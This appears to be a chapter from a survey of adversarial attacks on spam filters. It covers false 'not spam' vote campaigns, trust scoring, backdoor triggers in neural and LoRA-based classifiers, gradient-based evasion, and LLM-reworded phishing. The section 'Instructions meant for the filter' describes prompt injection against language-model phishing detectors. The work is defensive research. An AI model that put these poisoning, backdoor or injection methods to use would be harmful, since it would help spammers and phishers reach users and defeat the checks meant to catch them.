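Spammers mostly don't need to proceed in small steps. In the sphere model, a point too far away in one direction stays outside the sphere, whatever its other features are. But a filter that adds up token weights lets good words compensate for bad ones, so the spammer can train it on the full set of advertising words at once, provided the message contains enough padding.

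On the other hand, Huang and colleagues point out that a spammer has less influence over each feature than the network attacker does. The network attacker could change a single measurement dramatically by sending a huge amount of traffic over one link. SpamBayes counts a token only once per message, so weakening any particular word takes many messages.

Kloft and Laskov's limit has a counterpart in the running example. Suppose the filter gradually forgets old mail, and messages containing "refinance" that come from the spammer make up a share ν of the ham it learns. The word occurs in 10% of spam and 0.2% of other ham, so its weight eventually settles at

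$$\ln\frac{0.1}{\nu+0.002(1-\nu)}$$

If ν is 1%, the weight settles at 2.12, and the filter keeps blocking the unpadded advertisement however long the spammer continues. The advertisement gets through at about 1.2%, or at about 4.9% if it contains three such words. There is a limit here too, but it gives little protection because the word was so rare in ham to begin with. A large mail service receives so much legitimate mail that a spammer would have to send many messages to reach even 1.2%, whereas less than one a day would be enough for someone who gets 50 legitimate messages a day.

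The biggest difference between the network detector and a spam filter is labels. The detector has none, so nobody contradicts the attacker's data. A spam filter also learns from examples of spam, and users can correct its mistakes. Huang and colleagues expected users to notice attack messages among their normal mail and retrain the filter on them, but to be less likely to notice legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam. Corrections therefore work against a spammer whose preparatory mail becomes more like an advertisement each week, because each step makes a user more likely to report it.

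Neither defence transfers easily to spam filters. ANTIDOTE relies on medians, but the word "refinance" is absent from nearly all ham, so its median count is zero before and after the attack. Monitoring false positives works for the sphere because moving the sphere towards the target leaves some legitimate points outside. Desensitizing a spam filter tends to reduce false positives, so its owner would have to look for missed spam instead, and that depends on users reporting it honestly.

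## False "not spam" reports and backdoors in shared filters, 2011 to 2026

On a webmail service whose filter learns from millions of users, a spammer can label their own mail as ham. They send the advertisement to accounts they control, find it in the spam folder and click "Not Spam". Unlike the preparatory mail for a personal filter, the message doesn't have to look harmless, because the spammer labels it.

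Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, most of them at Yahoo, warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that open membership made shared filters vulnerable to false "not spam" reports.

### What a vote is worth

*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes two ways Gmail used these clicks. They helped Gmail count how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, and it turned the counts into a reputation. Mail from sources with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. Gmail also fed the clicks to the system that learned rules about messages. A false "not spam" vote can therefore weaken the evidence in the advertisement's words and also improve the sender's reputation, which helps all of the sender's mail, whatever it contains.

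Honest "not spam" votes are rare because most people rarely look in the spam folder. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) examined a sample of reports from a large email provider, with about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. A spammer with a few thousand accounts could therefore cast a noticeable share of the "not spam" votes. Sorting the spam folder by score could have encouraged more honest votes at Google, but Taylor and colleagues decided against it because spammers could also have learned from the order how their test messages had scored.

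A provider also needs examples of ham, and it may take them from inbox mail that nobody has reported. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, this practice could teach the filter that most of it is legitimate. They used various rules of thumb to avoid the problem, which they didn't describe.

### The Hotmail lawsuit

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several others over false "not spam" votes at Hotmail. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010) gave the company's account, which alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reported that the complaint also mentioned DeCaptcher, a service that solved the puzzles websites use to stop automated sign-ups.

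MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the accounts moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. That is more than six times the daily "not spam" reports in Zheleva and colleagues' sample, though the two figures may come from different services. An associate of Mizhen then told Microsoft that the messages couldn't be spam, citing statistics that people were moving them out of their junk folders. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the mail.

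These are one side's allegations, and Mizhen didn't respond to MediaPost's request for comment. If they are true, the intent is obvious. The evidence of success is harder to interpret, because the false votes seem to have worked at least partly by persuading a person rather than by making a filter learn the wrong weights.

Microsoft (2010) also published a blog post, *Microsoft sues Hotmail spammers*, that explains how the "not spam" votes could affect the filter itself. Enough votes would lead the filter to treat the content as legitimate before the spammer sent it to everyone else on Hotmail, which makes this a desensitization attack. The blogger thought few spammers would do so much manual work.

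### Votes from hijacked accounts

By 2011, spammers had automated false "not spam" reports. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that bots were using accounts spammers had taken over to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. They called this a vote gaming attack. It mainly helped spammers by letting an IP address send spam for longer before the provider blocked it.

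A hijacked account is better than a new one for making false "not spam" reports, because its owner may have years of ordinary mail and honest votes on record. According to *BotGraph*, a paper on finding bot-controlled accounts, spammers also used networks of infected computers to sign up for millions of new accounts at AOL, Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo.

Ramachandran and colleagues detected the voters by clustering, or grouping accounts that behave alike. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the general reason this should work, which is that a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. Although a single false vote looks like an honest mistake, thousands of accounts making the same mistakes look coordinated.

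The method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods designed to find accounts that send spam. This is strong evidence that the attack was common at that provider, but weaker evidence about how much additional spam reached people, since the method counted accounts. If the false positive rate means the share of innocent accounts that the method flags, a service with 100 million innocent users would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. That may be acceptable if the service only ignores their votes, but not if it closes their accounts.

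### Attempts on Gmail

The best-known report from Gmail comes from Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called this model skewing, because the attacker tries to shift the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks.

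This is first-hand evidence from the defender that spammers attempted causative integrity attacks on one of the world's largest filters. Bursztein inferred their intent from the reports, which is reasonable given the scale and the lack of any other obvious motive. But he doesn't say whether any of the four attempts got more spam delivered, and a company has little reason to publish that. We also can't tell from his account how many attempts Google missed.

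### Buying engagement

There is some evidence that "not spam" reports work on a small scale. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, needed mail from its new domains to reach inboxes, but services such as Gmail and Outlook tend to treat new domains as spam. The researchers exchanged legitimate messages between their own accounts and marked any that landed in a spam folder as "not spam". After that, all their legitimate mail arrived. They weren't testing the reports, so they did not compare these domains with ones that exchanged messages without reporting any as "not spam". Google Cloud documentation also lists a "Not Spam" click among the things that help a sender's mail reach Gmail inboxes.

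Companies now sell false "not spam" reports as part of a service called "warm-up". GMass, which used to offer such a service, says these tools send mail from a customer's account to designated accounts, which open it, answer some of it and mark it as "not spam". The usual customer is a business that sends unsolicited sales mail and may not think of itself as a spammer. Spamhaus, which tracks spam, says a growing number of businesses evade filters, and that warm-up tools and fake engagement services are among their methods.

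GMass withdrew its warm-up service and says that warm-up now violates many providers' terms. Growbots, another vendor, turned warm-up off for Gmail after Google threatened to cut off companies' access to its API if they didn't. It kept the feature for Outlook and for accounts connected in other ways. Google can enforce such a rule only against companies that need something from it, and even there enforcement looks patchy. In November 2025 Google's own marketplace still listed WarmInbox, an app that simulates opens, clicks and replies from a network of inboxes. These sources are enough to establish that there is a market for fake engagement, but not how well it works, since most claims about that come from the people selling it.

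### Trusting some voters more than others

A provider could give more weight to users whose past reports were right. Zheleva and colleagues designed a system of this kind, in which each user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1. New users start at 0. A user who is among the first to report a message that the trusted users collectively judge to be spam gains trust, at most once per period (a day, say), and a user who votes "not spam" on such a message loses it every time:

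$$T\leftarrow T+\alpha(1-T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\leftarrow T-\beta T$$

The system groups nearly identical messages and blocks a group when the trust scores of the trusted users who reported it total more than a threshold. It doesn't use "not spam" votes to unblock mail, but the researchers suggested that the same scores could show which of those votes to believe.

When α is small and β is large, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and a user needs a score of 0.9 to count as trusted. A new account then needs at least 22 days of correct reports to become trusted. A single false "not spam" vote cuts its score to about 0.09, and it needs another 21 days to recover.

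The researchers simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious and reported far more often than the rest. With these strict settings, no malicious users became trusted, but only 78% of the honest users did. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, malicious users made up 14% of the trusted group, so the system hardly screened anyone out.

In that simulation, the malicious users sent correct reports only 30% of the time. When they reported correctly more often, some joined the trusted group even under the strict settings, although they stayed below 20% of that group as long as they were a small share of all users. In practice, spammers can easily earn trust by reporting other spammers' mail, which also gets rid of competitors. A hijacked account may not need the 22 days.

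An attacker wouldn't need many accounts either. In tests on real reports, the researchers ended up with 34,803 trusted users, a trust threshold of 0.3 and a blocking threshold of 0.2% of the number of trusted users. By their formula, about 230 barely trusted accounts, or 70 fully trusted ones, would be enough to decide a verdict. A provider can raise the thresholds, but honest reports are sparse. Of the spam groups that had got past the existing filter, 43.8% had at least one trusted report, and the share fell sharply when the system required more than one.

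*SocialFilter* (2009) describes a related system in which users trust others whose reports agree with their own. In simulations, colluding spammers who filed false reports got very little trust and had little effect. This result also depends on false reporters disagreeing with honest users often enough to stand out.

### Limiting what one voter can do

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.

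A cap on votes per account stops one busy account, but a spammer can spread the votes over more accounts. In the running example, a filter trained on 250,000 messages of each kind needed about 2,900 messages labelled ham before it delivered the "refinance" offer. With a cap of ten per account, that takes about 290 accounts. Bursztein notes that such limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and IP addresses. The cap still raises the spammer's costs, and it makes the attack depend on many accounts acting together, which clustering can detect.

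Attenberg and colleagues tried to limit the effect of bad labels by giving each user a personal filter on top of the shared one. For a user called Barney, the filter scores the word "viagra" by adding a shared weight to a personal weight that applies only to his mail. If Barney likes such mail, his votes can change his personal weight instead of the shared one. Storing separate weights for every user would take too much memory, so a hash function assigns words and user-word pairs to a fixed number of weights, and some of them end up with the same weight.

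The combined filter left 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone in a test on 3.2 million emails to 400,000 Yahoo users. The researchers then simulated malicious users in a public email collection by giving random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of its users. Both filters got worse, but the combined one still performed clearly better when it had enough memory.

Random labels are an odd model of a spammer, because they partly cancel out, whereas a spammer's votes all push the same way. Attenberg and colleagues argued that random labels are the harder case, because a personal filter could learn to reverse the votes of someone who always lies. But that would protect only the liar's own inbox, which the spammer doesn't care about. When one account reports 1,000 messages, its personal weights can absorb much of the effect, but when 1,000 accounts report one message each, every report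 moves the shared weights and each account's personal weights move only once. The design should therefore work well against an eccentric user but less well against a botnet.

### Testing the new filter before release

A provider can also check the newly trained filter instead of the votes. Bursztein suggests running it alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its verdicts, to see how much the verdicts have changed. He also suggests keeping a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal mail that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Either check needs to run only once per retraining, whereas Reject On Negative Impact tests the effect of individual messages.

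A filter that has become tolerant of the word "refinance" will fail a test against the golden dataset if the dataset contains plenty of "refinance" spam. But if the spammer is preparing to sell something new, the dataset may contain nothing like it, and the filter will pass. Comparing the new filter with the old one can miss a gradual attack. Mail changes all the time, so some differences are normal, and a patient attacker can keep each week's change within the normal range, as in the boiling-frog attack on network detectors.

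### Backdoors

A backdoor is designed to evade this kind of test. The attacker trains the filter to block spam as usual unless a message contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. The owner's test messages don't contain the trigger, so the filter appears to work properly.

Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, tested this on a filter built from an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in sequence. (A BadNet is a network with a backdoor.) After removing empty messages from SpamAssassin's public mail, they had 1,045 spam and 4,031 ham messages, and they used 70% for training. People often end their emails with a quotation, so the researchers used two quotations as triggers, each in a separate experiment. They added the trigger to 10% of the training spam, about 73 messages, and relabelled those messages as ham. The table shows the averages of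 five runs for each trigger.

| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal filter: accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.44% | 97.18% |
| Normal filter: spam with the trigger that passes | 12.10% | 24.53% |
| Backdoored filter: accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.90% | 97.90% |
| Backdoored filter: spam with the trigger that passes | 100% | 99.36% |

The test set had only 157 spam messages, so 99.36% means one was blocked. The quotations also helped somewhat without any backdoor, probably by acting as a mild good word attack. Even so, the backdoor had a very large effect, which did not show up in accuracy on ordinary mail.

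As tested, the attack requires the attacker to have the training data, control the training and hand the finished filter to the victim. Roychoudhury and Veldanda accept that this may not apply to Google or Microsoft, which train their own filters. They had in mind small businesses that download a model or pay someone else to train one. They also mention that an attacker might slip messages containing triggers into public or third-party data. This is more plausible against a business that does its own training, but they didn't test how many such messages it would take among data the attacker doesn't control.

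### How a backdoor differs from desensitization

Desensitization and backdoors are both causative integrity attacks, and both can use spam falsely labeled as ham. Desensitization makes the filter more tolerant of a particular advertisement, so it also helps other people selling the same thing. A test on similar spam can reveal the damage. A backdoor works for any product, but it helps only those who know the trigger. Nelson's pseudospam attack on SpamBayes was close to a backdoor, since it taught the filter to trust a set of headers that the spammer could attach to any advertisement.

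How well a filter can learn such an exception depends on how it assigns weights. Naive Bayes learns it badly because it counts each word separately. If the spammer adds a trigger to 50 "refinance" offers and gets them labelled as ham, the trigger becomes a good word, but the weight of "refinance" also falls from 3.91 to 0.70. Offers without the trigger then get through too, so the spammer has accidentally desensitized the filter and made the attack easier to notice. Maxent filters and neural networks are more capable learners and easier to backdoor, because they fit all their weights together. Their training data still includes many "refinance" offers without the trigger that are labelled spam, so they fit the data best by keeping "refinance" suspicious and attributing the ham labels to the trigger.

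A backdoor can also last longer at a small business that installs a finished model and never retrains it. At a service that keeps retraining, users will report some of the spam that contains the trigger, and those labels will weaken the backdoor.

### Recent work on poisoned text classifiers

A backdoor's trigger can be a grammatical pattern instead of a phrase. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes Hidden Killer, a method that rewrites sentences to fit an unusual pattern, so blocking a suspicious quotation wouldn't help against it. The survey also covers attackers who distribute language models with the backdoor already in the weights, a modern form of Roychoudhury and Veldanda's supply problem.

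*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies the closest recent parallel to a spam filter, a classifier that labels text as either benign or an attempt to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The attacker puts a trigger phrase in front of harmful examples, labels them benign and adds them to the clean training data. This creates a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can share and attach to an existing model. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) studies how to remove backdoors. It uses rare words, fixed phrases and sentence structure as triggers, with 10% of the examples outside the attacker's target class poisoned.

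*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the attacker has no access to the model and only contributes mislabelled examples, about 3% of the training set, which suits a shared filter better. In Zheleva and colleagues' sample, 3% of all user reports would have been about 46,000 a day, well below the 200,000 that Microsoft alleged in the Hotmail case, so a large spammer may be able to produce enough reports. But these studies put the poisoned examples directly into the training set, whereas a spammer voting at a webmail service would first have to get them past the caps, the trust scores and the search for coordinated accounts.

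## Attacks on neural and language-model filters, 2013 to 2026

A spammer who can't get false votes past a provider's checks still has to write messages that the current filter accepts. That task changed when filters moved from counting words to neural networks. A counting filter gives "meeting" the same weight in every message. A neural filter turns each word into a list of numbers, which training adjusts until words used in similar ways have similar numbers. It then combines these lists in several layers to produce a score, so a word's effect on the score depends on the rest of the message. "Meeting" might lower the score by 2.77 beside "agenda" but by only 0.4 beside "refinance".

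A fixed list of good words is less reliable against a neural filter. But because training works by small adjustments, the network's score changes smoothly with its inputs, and an attacker can use this to work out which changes lower the score.

### Following the slope

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first published in 2013, described a general way to do this. The attacker looks for the altered message *x* with the lowest score *g*, within a limited budget of changes to the original message *x*⁰:

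$$\min_x\ g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here *d* measures the size of the change. The budget *d*_max could be the number of words the spammer can alter before the advertisement loses its meaning. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the score changes with each feature, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The attacker repeats this, moving back to the nearest message within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The attacker keeps lowering the score after it falls below the threshold, because the filter's owner could catch a message that barely evades the filter by adjusting the threshold slightly.

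When a filter adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere, so the method becomes a good word attack that uses the strongest words first. With a neural filter, the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after every step. An email can't contain half a word, so the attacker chooses the whole-word change that best matches the downward direction.

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, not on spam filters. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing keywords could break a file, so the attacker could only add them. The researchers set each detector to block 0.5% of legitimate files. An attacker who knew everything about a linear detector got almost every malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

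The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. The reason lies in the last step of the calculation, which squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient at any point contains the factor

$$g(x)\,\bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)$$

which is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the score is 0.999. For a file that the network considered certainly malicious, a small step hardly changed the score, and the search stopped.

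The researchers got around this by adding a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

$$F(x)=g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over *n* legitimate examples *x*_i. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to an example, *h* sets how close it has to be, and λ sets how much the similarity counts. This term still moves the file towards legitimate ones where the score is flat, which made the attack on the neural networks far more successful. Much of the networks' apparent resistance had come from a weakness in the attack's search. The term made the attack on the linear detector less effective, because it led the search away from the most direct route.

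### Attacking a substitute

Calculating the gradient requires the filter's internal weights, which a spammer doesn't have, so Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a substitute. The attacker collects examples similar to the target's training data, labels them with the target's verdicts, trains a detector of the same type on them, and follows the substitute's gradient. The attack transfers if examples that fool the substitute also fool the target.

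A substitute trained on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, worked almost as well as complete knowledge of the target. Training the substitute on the target's verdicts instead of the true labels made little difference, because the target classified nearly all the files correctly. An attacker with a suitable collection of labelled mail might therefore be able to prepare the attack without sending the filter any test messages, whereas the searches with proven query bounds needed thousands.

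Vorobeychik and Li's later work on copying filters gives one reason to expect attacks on a copy to work on the original, since a copy that agrees with the original on ordinary mail has probably learned many of the same signs of spam. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that the success of both poisoning and evasion attacks depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. A substitute also helps against models with no usable gradient, such as decision trees and random forests, which sort messages through yes-or-no tests. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes attacking these models through a substitute with a smooth score.

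Such an attack may produce only a list of feature values, but the spammer needs an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) checks whether seven attacks on spam filters produced a complete email. Five did, and the other two produced only feature values. One of the five, from 2018, replaced words with others of similar meaning and kept only sentences that a language model rated as natural. It evaded naive Bayes and two kinds of neural network. Another paraphrased whole sentences as well as words.

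### Six neural filters and four kinds of change

Hotoğlu and colleagues ran a much broader test on email in 2025. They used three public collections: SpamAssassin's, with 2,400 spam and 6,954 ham messages; one based on Enron's mail, with 17,171 spam and 16,545 ham; and TREC 2007, with 50,199 spam and 25,220 ham. They trained on 80% of each collection and tested on the rest.

Five of the six filters were trained only on this mail. Two were LSTMs, which process words in sequence, and one of these had attention, a mechanism that gives some words more influence than others. The third was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. The fourth was a dense network, which connects every input to every unit of the next layer, and the fifth was a transformer, which compares all the words in a message with one another. The sixth, DistilBERT, is a small transformer that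 had already been trained on a large body of general text.

The researchers chose which words to change by giving the LSTM each word as a one-word message and recording the spam probability it returned. They changed high-scoring words in spam and low-scoring words in ham. At word level, they changed 3% of the words in the collection by deleting them or replacing them with an unknown-word marker, a synonym or an antonym. At character level, they swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced 30% of the letters in the chosen words. At sentence level, they added a typical ham sentence to spam, a typical spam sentence to ham, or both.

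The table gives accuracy on the Enron mail before any attack and under the most damaging version of each kind of change. The last column shows how the same filters did on 1,000 new emails that GPT-3.5 wrote, half of them spam.

| Filter | No attack | Words | Characters | Sentences | GPT-3.5 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 64.4% | 85.3% | 45.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.8% |
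| Convolutional | 98.9% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

(The sentence figure for DistilBERT repeats a row printed for the dense network. The study's other counts imply 68.7%.)

All the word scores came from the LSTM, so the word and character results for the other five filters also show how well the attacks transfer. Under the word attack, DistilBERT's accuracy fell as far as the LSTM's, while the transformer's fell by only about 12 percentage points. High accuracy before the attack didn't predict which filters would resist it.

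Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, leaving accuracy between 93.8% and 97.4%. Many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the attack changed few words. The 2018 synonym attack chose replacements partly by their effect on the filter's score, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The choice of which words to change mattered a great deal. Hotoğlu and colleagues also tried an older scoring method, which hides each word of a message in turn and measures the effect on the verdict. It took hours, while the single-word scores took under a minute, and it usually did less damage. Both methods require the attacker to see a numerical score, which a spammer with an ordinary account normally can't. The attacks were less successful on TREC 2007, where the researchers changed only 0.3% of the words.

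The accuracy figures don't show how much spam got through. The Enron test set was about half spam, so 55% accuracy means that the LSTM misclassified nearly all of one class. The study's explanation is that spam passes as ham once its spammy words are gone. But the LSTM's recall, defined in the study as the share of spam caught, stays above 99% under the same attack. If that figure is right, the filter was blocking ham instead, which is possible because the attack altered ham too. The word and character results are therefore good evidence that small changes can confuse neural filters, but weak evidence that a spammer could use such changes to get spam delivered.

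The sentence attack gives a clearer result, because one version changes only spam. Adding a ham sentence to each spam message left five of the six filters 91% to 98% accurate. (The study's table gives 59% for the convolutional network, but the text calls all six filters resilient to this attack, and the figure seems to belong to the attack on ham.) Most of the damage from the sentence attack came from adding spam sentences to legitimate mail, which doesn't help a spammer. But a single sentence is a mild good word attack, and the researchers didn't test longer padding.

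They also found it hard to verify that an altered message still worked as spam. Deleting the words that sell a product may get an email delivered, but the email may then no longer sell the product.

### Spam that a language model writes or rewords

The GPT-3.5 emails reduced the performance of every filter except DistilBERT more than any of the edits did, although nobody had designed the emails to evade these filters. The other five filters performed worse than chance. By the study's recall figures, they caught less than 8% of the generated spam and DistilBERT caught 98%, but the uncertainty about the labels applies here too.

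The age of the training mail may have been part of the problem. The Enron collection dates from the early 2000s, and a filter trained on it might also do badly on recent spam written by people. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that the collections are outdated, but they had no recent human-written mail for comparison. DistilBERT's pretraining on general text probably helped it with unfamiliar wording. The emails were also written from scratch, so the test doesn't show what happens when a spammer asks a model to reword an existing advertisement.

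Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested rewording on filters that were themselves language models. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded, whether an email was safe or phishing, which is mail that tricks people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information. On 1,000 emails of each kind, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude 94% and Grok 88%. Such a filter needs no training on the recipient's mail, so a desensitization attack through that mail can't change it unless the owner trains the model on it.

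The rewording test used phishing emails that all three models had identified correctly. GPT-4o rewrote them in polished business language without changing their requests, which left 189 usable messages. Claude then missed 24 (12.7%), GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%) and Grok missed none. The filters' instructions listed poor grammar as one sign of phishing, and the rewriting removed it.

These rates are low compared with the results for the older neural filters, but the tests were different. Hasan and colleagues started with phishing that every model easily recognised, and they rewrote each message once, without using the filter's verdict to improve it. A spammer who kept rewriting until a message passed would probably do better.

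Grok's perfect score is less impressive because a filter that flags many legitimate emails is also hard to evade. In a separate test on 170 legitimate English emails, Grok called 24.1% phishing, against 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the average false positive rate rose to 43.3% for Grok, 24.1% for Claude and 13.7% for GPT-4o. Biggio and colleagues had set their detectors to block only 0.5% of legitimate files. By that standard, none of the three models could safely block mail on its own.

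This problem is worse in ordinary mail, where most messages are legitimate and even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Hasan and colleagues also tested the models on a set of 200 emails, only 20 of them phishing, using three phrasings of the question. On average, about a third of the messages the models flagged were legitimate, though the exact share is uncertain because the set contained so few phishing emails.

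### Instructions meant for the filter

A language model that reads an email may treat part of it as an instruction. Prompt injection is an attempt to exploit this. It is called indirect when the instruction is in material the model processes, such as an email, instead of coming from the model's user. Word-counting filters aren't vulnerable to prompt injection because they can't follow instructions.

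Hasan and colleagues added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. Grok classified 12.3% of them as safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. The models may have missed some of these emails even without the injected instruction. Grok's overall accuracy without it had been 88%.

A second test allows a better comparison. The researchers made six versions of each of the 189 reworded emails, each with a different kind of misleading text added, such as false claims of authority, for a total of 1,134 messages.

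| Filter | Reworded emails missed | Reworded emails with injected text missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% |

Adding the text seems to have made the phishing easier for two of the three models to catch, probably because legitimate mail rarely contains instructions on how to classify it, so their presence is a sign of phishing. If so, a sender who had already disguised a message well would do better to leave the instructions out. This holds only for the fixed, rather blunt texts in the experiment. An attacker who could test many versions against the filter might find one that works.

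*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) studies the same weakness in language models that inspect websites for phishing. The attacker controls the page's code, appearance and address, so the instruction can go in several places. The paper classifies these attacks and proposes ways to harden the detectors. HTML email offers similar opportunities. Spammers were hiding white text on a white background in 2003, and a model that reads the underlying code would process text that the recipient can't see. Comparing the code with the displayed message would expose some of these tricks, because ordinary senders have little reason to hide sentences.

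### From the text score to the inbox

In all these email experiments, an attack succeeds if a text model misclassifies the message. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed links, numbers and punctuation before running their filters. Hasan and colleagues assumed that nothing else checked the sender's identity. Real mail systems use much of the information these studies left out.

Authentication lets the receiving server check the domain that a message claims to come from. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and cryptographically sign each message. Rewording a message won't make a forged sender pass these checks. But these checks establish only who is responsible for a message, so a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail correctly. The spammer must then overcome the domain's lack of reputation, because a new domain has no good record to offset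 suspicion.

Links and volume are also hard to disguise with better writing. A language model can word every copy of an advertisement differently, which would weaken systems that group nearly identical messages, such as the one Zheleva and colleagues designed. The copies still have to lead buyers to the same seller, so a filter can look for a shared web address or phone number. It can also detect when a domain that sent nothing last week sends a million messages. Spammers can divide the mail among many domains and links, but they have to pay for these and replace the ones that providers block.

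Mail from a hijacked account authenticates correctly and benefits from the owner's good reputation, so it gets past several of these checks at once. Suppose rewording gets 12.7% of messages past a text model, and a sender check independently passes one in ten. About 1.3% of messages then get past both. If the messages come from a hijacked account that always passes the sender check, 12.7% get through until the volume of mail reveals the hijacking.

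Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, designed a test that separates the two kinds of evidence. They used language models to turn real emails into 23,100 variants, with controlled changes in length and in details such as names. Each variant is labelled phishing, spam or valid, and comes with information about its links and attachments. They tested the language models Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro first on the subject and body alone, then with the sender, links and attachments added. The wording is the same both times, so the difference in results shows how much the added evidence helps the model. The test doesn't measure reputation or volume, which a mail system learns from many messages.

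### Poisoning a model that reads headers

Features outside a message's text are harder to fake in some ways, but a model that learns from them can still learn the wrong thing. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment on Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine, a neural network that ignores the message body. It uses the order of the technical headers, the name of the program that sent the message, and the Message-Id, a unique label whose format depends on that program. Spammers who imitate a company often get these details wrong.

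DeepQuarantine temporarily holds suspicious messages instead of blocking them. Meanwhile, Kaspersky's staff and automated systems analyse new spam and write rules against it. The system then rescans the held messages and delivers those that match no rule. DeepQuarantine is trained on mail received by customers who have agreed to share data, labelled with the wider anti-spam system's verdicts. Anyone who sends those customers mail can therefore add to the training set.

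The Kaspersky team considered an availability attack in which the attacker wants to delay a rival company's mail. The attacker sends obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The anti-spam system correctly labels it as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to treat those headers as suspicious. Once such messages made up more than 5% of the training data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the company's real mail. Its precision and recall on the test data barely changed, so the usual checks before release would have missed the problem. But the training set has more than 100 million emails, so the attacker would have to send over 5 million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect.

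A backdoor needed far fewer false messages, about 100,000 out of 100 million, or 0.1% of the training data. Some mail programs put the time of sending in the Message-Id, so the team gave the false messages a timestamp matching the day the new model would go into use. In a third experiment, they set the timestamp a year ahead. The tests before release revealed nothing, because no current mail carried the trigger.

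To protect the model, the team considered the measures Bursztein recommends. They noted that a botnet can get around limits on any one source and that a fixed set of test emails would gradually go out of date, so they preferred to compare each new model with the previous one. Standard statistical tests were so sensitive on large samples that they detected differences even between two models trained on clean data, but smaller samples often contained none of the affected company's mail.

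Their solution uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of scores would have to shift to match another. They measured this distance between the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail and compared it with the distances between clean models trained at different times. The test did not flag normal updates, and it detected the poisoned models except those with the delayed trigger. For these, the team recommends auditing the training data for backdoors.

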